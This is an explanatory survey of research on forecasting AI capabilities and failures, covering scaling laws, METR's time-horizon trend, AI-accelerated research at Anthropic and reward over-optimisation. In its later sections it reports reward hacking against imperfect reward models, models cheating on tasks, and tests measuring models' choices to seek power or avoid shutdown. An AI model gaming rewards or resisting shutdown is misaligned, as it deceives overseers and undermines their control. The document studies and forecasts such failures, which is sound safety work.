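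*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that both sides of the debate have overlooked chance. Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers of 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could usually do the longer sums and those that usually could not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model at each size might therefore see either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

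The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a metric with no pass/fail threshold. Successful models first appeared quite abruptly as size increased, for example at three layers, but most models of that size still failed. Networks may therefore be able to learn an ability at a much smaller size than the one at which people first notice it.

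Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters. They made 80 copies, each with its last layer randomly reset, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the text, some copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored 25 per cent or more. A model three times as large reached about 25 per cent or more every time. The split is real and also appeared in the loss, but it is weak evidence about what the models know, because a model can score 25 per cent by guessing in the right format.

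Their experiment on grammar is more relevant to safety. Small networks learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fit both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a simpler one based on word order. Most of the six-layer networks applied the correct rule to every new sentence, but some applied it to none. A developer could not have told from the training examples which rule a network had learned.

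These networks are small because training hundreds of large ones would cost too much. If large models vary in the same way, a good forecast of an ability has to include both the probability that a training run will produce it and the expected score if it does. A developer that trains its largest model only once can't measure that probability directly.

### How often the formula holds

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks in the data from Gadre and colleagues and checked how many followed a simple formula. Only 18 did, or 39 per cent. They sorted the other 28 into five irregular shapes:

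- **Inverse:** the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction at least once.
- **Noisy:** the score improves overall, but individual models scatter widely around the trend.
- **Trendless:** the score has no clear relation to the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the score stays flat and then rises steeply, in an S-shaped curve.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of held-out text can reverse a conclusion. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a different collection. Comparing the two collections requires measuring every model's loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on C4, RedPajama looked like the better training text for CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they measured it on computer code, C4 looked better. The models and their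 CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons, and only the losses differed. A model trained on more code will have a lower loss on code, but this doesn't make it better at conversation.

Small changes in an experiment can alter the shape of a curve too. A second project trained models on some of the same text and tested them on ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. The projects differed in the number of answer options they used, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores in the second project showed no trend because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

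Lourie and colleagues note that they relied on two projects, which may share biases they missed. They also limit their conclusion to current practice. Training neural networks was once notoriously difficult and is now routine, and they think better ways of measuring and fitting might make these forecasts routine too. The figure of 39 per cent also depends on the models, which had at most 6.9 billion parameters. Some tasks may look trendless only because they were too hard for every model in the set. The result is compatible with the accurate forecast by Gadre and colleagues, who chose easier tasks and forecast an average, in which irregularities partly cancel. The result still means that developers should check that a task has followed the formula in their own models before using the formula to forecast.

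### Why individual tests are hard to forecast

The way multiple-choice tests are scored also makes results harder to predict from training compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this problem through five families of models and twelve tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A scoring program divides the probability the model gives each option by the total for all the options, and the model gets the mark if the correct option has the largest share. On a set of difficult science questions, the logarithm of the correct option's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 per cent of questions. After the division, only 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high, and the final marks were even less closely correlated with compute.

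The division makes the score harder to predict because the score then depends on the probabilities of the wrong options too. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the only alternative 0.01. The correct option's share is 67 per cent, so the model is marked correct. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The correct option's probability has doubled, but its share has fallen to 44 per cent, so the model is marked wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale. Graded metrics can smooth out a jump and still be hard to predict. The Brier score, for example, uses the same shares and is hardly more predictable than accuracy.

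Scores also fluctuate during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this in models with 1 billion parameters. Accuracy on the same science questions varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The paper also used smaller models to forecast how a 13-billion-parameter model would do on 30 tests. Noisier tests tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65. Averaging over checkpoints and switching to less noisy metrics both helped.

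Noise makes forecasts harder to judge as well as harder to make. If a score typically moves by two points between checkpoints, a forecast that comes within half a point was partly lucky, so one such success is weak evidence that the method works.

To predict irregular score curves, Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on records of 144 training runs and 66 tasks instead of choosing a formula. Its inputs are a model's scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens. From the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted later scores with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the model's true later losses. About 90 per cent of the improvement came from using earlier scores, and the rest from the token probabilities. The network also gives uncertainty ranges for its predictions,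 and those meant to contain 80 per cent of the true scores contained 78 per cent.

The network did just as well on 13 tasks held out of its training, so it had not memorised a curve for each task. But all 66 tasks are classification tasks, and it is unclear whether the same patterns hold for long pieces of work. The network also forecasts the rest of a run already under way, so it could warn a developer partway through training but not before it starts.

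### When larger models do worse

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, with a top prize of $100,000. Entrants submitted examples of a task, an argument for why it mattered, and results from GPT-3 models of different sizes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that the contest identified 11 such tasks, mostly ones in which memorised patterns, distractions or misleading correlations caused errors.

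*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that some of these declines reversed at larger scales, although four tasks kept getting worse under the standard set-up. Even where scores recovered, the largest model often did no better than the smallest, and the best model was often close to chance. Still, a developer who saw only the falling part of such a curve would have wrongly predicted further decline.

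Hakim looked for the same effect in ordinary tests, using 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. On 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7 per cent), small models did better than large ones, by an average of 28 percentage points. Hakim suspected that the large models were writing too much and making errors as a result. In a follow-up with seven models, asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on these problems by 26 points and cut the gap from 44 points to 15. On the maths and science problems, the large models overtook the small ones.

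Hakim selected the problems because small models had done better on them, so part of the original gap may be chance and might have disappeared in any repeat of the test. But the effect of brevity is large, and it suggests that a low score can reflect how testers ask the question. That matters for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is supposed to be reassuring.

### Earlier warning of dangerous abilities

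Wei and colleagues warned that risks, such as unintended deception and the production of harmful content, could emerge as unexpectedly as abilities. Many dangerous abilities depend on a chain of steps. Someone breaking into a computer network has to find a weakness, exploit it, gain wider access and avoid detection, and a failure at any stage can end the attempt. With ten steps, the arithmetic is the same as for a ten-token answer. A model that completes each step half the time succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and will score zero on a 50-task test about 95 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds on about a third of attempts. If one generation of models is at the lower level and the next is at the higher one, a pass-or-fail test will probably give no warning of the jump. Even the weaker model may be dangerous if a user can fail repeatedly without serious consequences.

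A much larger test can detect rare successes, but a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a success that happens once in 1,000 times, compared with 27 attempts when the success rate is 11 per cent. A graded score gives a similar warning with less effort, because it shows improvement long before the pass rate is high. If testers count how many of the ten steps a model completes before its first failure, the average is 1.0 when the model is 50 per cent reliable at each step, 3.6 at 80 per cent and 5.9 at 90 per cent.

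Testers can also check each step separately by giving the model the correct results of all the earlier steps, so that a failure at step two doesn't hide an ability to do step seven. Wei and colleagues proposed a related experiment, in which researchers would build a task from several sub-tasks and track how each one improves with scale. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance at each of four steps and a 2 per cent chance at a fifth. Its average across the steps is 76 per cent, but its chance of completing the chain is only 1.6 per cent. If the fifth step improves to 90 per cent, the chance for the whole chain rises to 73 per cent. The weakest step is therefore the most important one to track, and may also be a good place for a safeguard.

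The product will be too low for a model that notices and repairs its mistakes, and too high for one that loses track of a long task. The steps usually reflect how a person would do the job, and a model might find a route that skips the hardest one. The weakest step may also improve suddenly, like the exam scores that Du and colleagues studied. Testing it separately would then show which step will cause the jump, but not when. Poorly chosen instructions can lower the score on a single step just as they can on a whole task. Testers have to think of a dangerous ability before they can divide it into steps, so these methods give no warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

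## Extrapolating capability trends to future models

To forecast a large model's performance from smaller models, a developer has to train the smaller ones and know how much compute the large one will use. Outsiders can do neither, but they can test released models, plot the results against release dates and extend the line. This kind of forecast doesn't use loss. It combines the effects of compute, data, training methods and everything else that changes from year to year, so it works only as long as their combined effect stays steady. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

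### How METR measures a time horizon

Most tests have a maximum score, so they stop being informative once models get close to it. METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR collects tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours has a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs a model on each task six times, using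 software that lets the model use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.

Next, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5. Suppose that h is one hour and b is 1. The model then has an 80 per cent chance on 15-minute tasks, 20 per cent on four-hour tasks and 10 per cent on nine-hour tasks. It reaches 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds.

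The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long models take to do them, which is usually several times less than people need. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, rather than all being close to 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

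Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, with horizons on a logarithmic axis. If the points lie on a straight line, the horizon doubles every d months, and after m months it is h₀·2^(m/d), where h₀ is the starting horizon.

### Testing the 2025 trend

In March 2025, METR estimated a horizon of about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model. According to METR's summary in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons had by then doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

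Twenty months later, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 7 hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, almost four times that, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The four-month doubling time that METR had mentioned as a possibility gives 32 hours, which is much closer.

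The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, so the change of tasks could explain part of the difference. But an earlier comparison on a single set of tasks also shows that the seven-month trend was too slow. On the set that METR adopted in January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes. The seven-month trend gives 3.3 hours a year after that model's release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end was above the 3.3 hours given by the trend.

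That January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60 per cent chance of a figure between 15 and 40. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra suspected that progress had sped up. Two months later, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The forecast now looks accurate against the 27 hours in METR's November report, although the tasks have changed.

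### How much the estimates depend on the tasks

The January revision shows how much the choice of tasks matters. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the organisation added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The models were the same, but the doubling times changed too:

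| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row uses their original estimates in both columns. The choice of starting year affects the estimated doubling time even more than the choice of tasks does. A forecaster in January 2026 could have defended any doubling time from three to six and a half months.

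METR agrees that the tasks are the main problem. METR (2026) found that other reasonable statistical assumptions mostly gave results within the published confidence intervals, which were already very wide. The mix of tasks mattered more, because about 230 tasks had to cover durations from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours.

The shortage was worst among the longest tasks. The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When a model succeeds at almost everything, only a few failures determine where the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent, so one or two tasks can move the horizon by hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The harder tasks in the November report are METR's attempt to extend the range.

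The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent. This is expected because multiplying every horizon by the same number does not affect the doubling time. An error that grew with task length would affect it, for example if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that and asked METR for the data.

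Another objection is that METR's method produces the straight line. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, once METR assumes this type of curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost bound to continue the trend, especially as developers are trying to improve on tasks of this kind. The point about the curve is partly right, since the curve converts modest gains in accuracy into large multiples of time, but it doesn't explain why accuracy keeps rising or how fast. The point about developers is harder to answer, because targeting these tasks could make the time horizon grow faster than general ability.

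*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, it finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023. It can't explain the growth from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months, because both horizons are above the range where difficulty hardly rises.

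### Whether the trend carries over to ordinary work

Critics also object that METR's tasks are unlike real jobs (e.g. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). METR concedes much of this. Its tasks come with clear instructions and need no background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and an experienced employee might need less time. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Long jobs also usually involve other people. METR (2026) notes that all its tasks are self-contained, so it is unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project.

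*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap in level is compatible with METR's view, since METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and it found similar exponential growth in other fields it examined. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, which is more damaging to the forecasts than the gap in level. If this continues, doubling times from METR's tasks will overstate progress on ordinary research work, but the record is short, covering only four months at one company.

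METR's November report included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks. A single time horizon can't represent both these tasks and tasks with checkable answers, and the trend on METR's chart describes the latter.

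### Why the line bent

When we extrapolate a trend, we assume that the process behind it stays the same, but the way developers build AI models has changed in at least two ways. One is the growth of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. It works best on tasks where a computer can check the answers, as in coding and maths, and METR's main tasks are of this type. A developer that moves much of its compute from predicting text to reinforcement learning may see several years of unusually fast progress on such tasks. It can't repeat the move once reinforcement learning takes up most of its compute, so this part of the acceleration might fade.

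Knowing about this change did not make the trend easy to forecast, because nobody had a formula for the size of its effect. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments that scaled-up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

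The other change is that AI now helps with AI research. A straight line on METR's chart means that the growth rate doesn't depend on how capable the models already are. If better models speed up the development of their successors, the growth rate rises with capability and the line curves upward. Harder research problems or a shortage of compute for experiments could offset this. AI assistance probably didn't start the bend, because the doubling time was already shorter for models released since 2023, when AI could do little research. It may have a much larger effect on future growth.

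### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

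Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their abilities, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

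METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year.

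Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material covers estimates of algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts. The attribution to AI is the hardest part to assess from outside. Outsiders can see test scores rising faster without knowing the cause, but to predict whether the rise will continue, they need to know how much of the work AI is doing and what limits it.

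Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working to produce the twofold speed-up. Progress comes from extra compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and used to provide between a third and a half of the progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Better algorithms require labour and compute for experiments. A simple model that gives the two equal weight makes algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must increase by a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easier discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up.

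Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits this answer. But the answer depends heavily on weighting experiments and labour equally. If experiments matter more, researchers would need an even greater speed-up to produce the same result. Self-reports are also a weak check, since people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that even a specialist, Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That range is below METR's interval for the main measure but overlaps the lower results from other analyses.

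### A safety threshold that rests on a forecast

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI's contribution could plausibly explain that rate. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

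The public data could not have settled whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, because METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below two and its confidence interval extends well to both sides. Cotra read the METR report as showing that progress had already passed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

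Including expected progress in the rule lets a company respond sooner when progress speeds up. Measuring a change in a growth rate takes months of new models, and by then the faster progress has already happened. But outsiders have to trust a forecast whose evidence is mostly secret, and a company with a commercial interest in continuing could just as easily forecast that it will stay below the threshold.

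### Forecasting one test from others

Observational scaling laws predict a model's performance on a test from its scores on other tests rather than from its release date, which is a crude proxy for what makes models better. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that a few underlying abilities could account for the models' scores on many tests. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned training compute into these abilities, but the same abilities predicted performance across families.

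For example, if one underlying ability S predicts a success rate of 1/(1 + exp(4 − 2S)) on a difficult task, the rate rises from 2 per cent at S = 0 to 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent at S = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities others had called emergent followed S-shaped curves like this one, which they could predict from weaker models. They also used simpler tests to predict accurately how GPT-4 would perform as an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools).

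This was a good test of the conversion from one set of scores to another, but GPT-4 already existed. Forecasting future agents also requires forecasting S itself. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) added that step by predicting a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, then predicting its test score from the rating. It forecast that the best agents would solve 87 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by the start of 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported about 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast was about six points too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low because it left out gains from letting models reason for longer.

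An error of six points is small for a forecast made almost a year ahead, but models were already doing well on this test and there were many earlier scores to fit. The method is much less useful for predicting an ability that no released model has shown.

### Trends in dangerous abilities

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) applied the time-horizon idea to hacking and estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that models could complete without help was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, compared with a factor of 10 at the 3.6-month doubling time that METR found a year later on its mostly software tasks. A security team that used a doubling time from the wrong set of tasks could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than three within a year. AISI's estimate describes models up to 2025, and METR's experience with its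 own seven-month trend is a reason not to rely on the estimate for long.

The 50 per cent level may also be the wrong one to track, since an attacker who can safely retry needs only an occasional success. In the earlier example, a model with a published horizon of one hour had a 10 per cent chance on nine-hour tasks, so its horizon is nine times as long for an attacker who can work with that success rate. An attacker who gets only one attempt would care more about the 80 per cent horizon, which was 15 minutes.

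Biology has no equally convenient scale. AISI found that models had already overtaken PhD-level experts at answering questions about failed laboratory experiments. Beyond that point, higher scores are weak evidence of whether a novice with a model could carry out dangerous work in a real laboratory, which also takes practical skill and access to materials. Extrapolating test scores can't settle this, so researchers need trials in which people attempt comparable but harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help.

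## Forecasting how often a model will fail

Trends in ability do not show how often a model will fail once people use it, so researchers have also looked for regularities in failures. Some regularities link the quality of a model's answers to how hard its developer optimises them against an imperfect measure. Others link the worst failure testers should expect to the number of queries they try.

### Optimising too hard for an imperfect reward

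Developers can't afford to have people judge every answer during reinforcement learning, so they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some answers score highly without being good, and the language model gives more of them as it is optimised harder. This is called reward over-optimisation, a kind of reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading).

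Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against these, and tracked the true reward. They optimised the language model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest.

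They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of ln(q/p), where q is an answer's probability under the new model and p its probability under the starting model. A KL divergence of 2.3 means that the new model's answers are typically about ten times as likely as before. For best-of-n, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward, R, follows

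R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method.

The slope of the first curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, and the gain is 1.25. Past the peak, answers get worse while the reward model's scores keep rising, so a developer who watches only those scores will miss the decline. The gain falls to zero at d = α/β. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

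Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula based on results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. This forecast extrapolates less than it seems to, because d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2 between 1,000 and 60,000 answers. The formula's constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the peak for different sizes.

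"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" offers a partial explanation for the two constants in its formula for the true reward. If the reward model's errors were only random noise, some of the optimisation would go into selecting answers that scored too high by chance, but under simple assumptions the true reward would still keep rising. The fall in true reward probably comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

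### Whether the curve holds elsewhere

Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn from people's choices without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used written marking criteria as the reward. A model's true score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 of training and then fell, while its score under the imperfect measure climbed to 72 per cent.

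The curve's constants transfer less well between models than its shape. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe over-optimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters at a KL divergence that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports close fits between model size and true reward but does not present them as a universal law, partly because they rest on only 16 configurations. A developer therefore has to measure the curve for its own system, which requires some independent check on whether answers are good.

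Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers. If true rewards follow a bell curve, the best of these answers should be at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. The peak reward should therefore grow roughly as √(ln M), and increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent. In an experiment over that range with their smallest reward model, this rule accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward. A rule based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so the experiment is stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula.

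Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh judgements as the language model changes. Under Gao and colleagues' assumptions, splitting the optimisation into k rounds adds βd ln k to the true reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may not hold for models capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, because none of the models they studied could do so.

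### Why small tests miss rare failures

The true reward is an average, and a dangerous failure can be too rare to change it noticeably. If a failure has probability p on each query, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A one-in-100,000 failure has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 queries and a 63 per cent chance in 100,000. In a million queries it is almost certain to appear, probably about ten times.

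A model that passes every test query may still fail many times in a large service. After 1,000 queries with no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the model's failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a service that handles a billion queries would have about 3 million failures.

Recording only whether each answer was bad also discards information. A query that gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will almost always pass a single trial, as will one that gets it once in a trillion. But the first suggests that a larger set of queries might include some that get harmful answers more often.

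### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Testers can estimate this by sampling many answers. If they care about one exact answer, they can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities in a single run, which takes much less compute. Most of the experiments used this second method.

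They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Probabilities of one in a million, one in 10,000 and one half give scores of −2.63, −2.22 and 0.37. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolating the scores can't produce an impossible probability.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests why the scores might be predictable. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of cases above a high threshold falls along a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues fit

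ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

to the ten highest scores in the test, with a negative. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose that the line puts the worst of 100 queries at one in a million and the worst of 1,000 at one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln p by two-thirds:

| Number of queries | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst query |
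|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. The extrapolation suggests that a million queries would include one that the model fails on 1 time in 15.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determined its forecast of the extremes. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50) for the straight-line method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. The straight-line method gave false reassurance by underestimating the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per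 cent for the baseline.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72 per cent were. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer can't tell in advance whether a forecast is within a factor of ten, and the method gives no uncertainty range.

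The method also worked for a less adversarial risk. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have made the misaligned choice more likely than not, and in those cases the error rose to 0.14.

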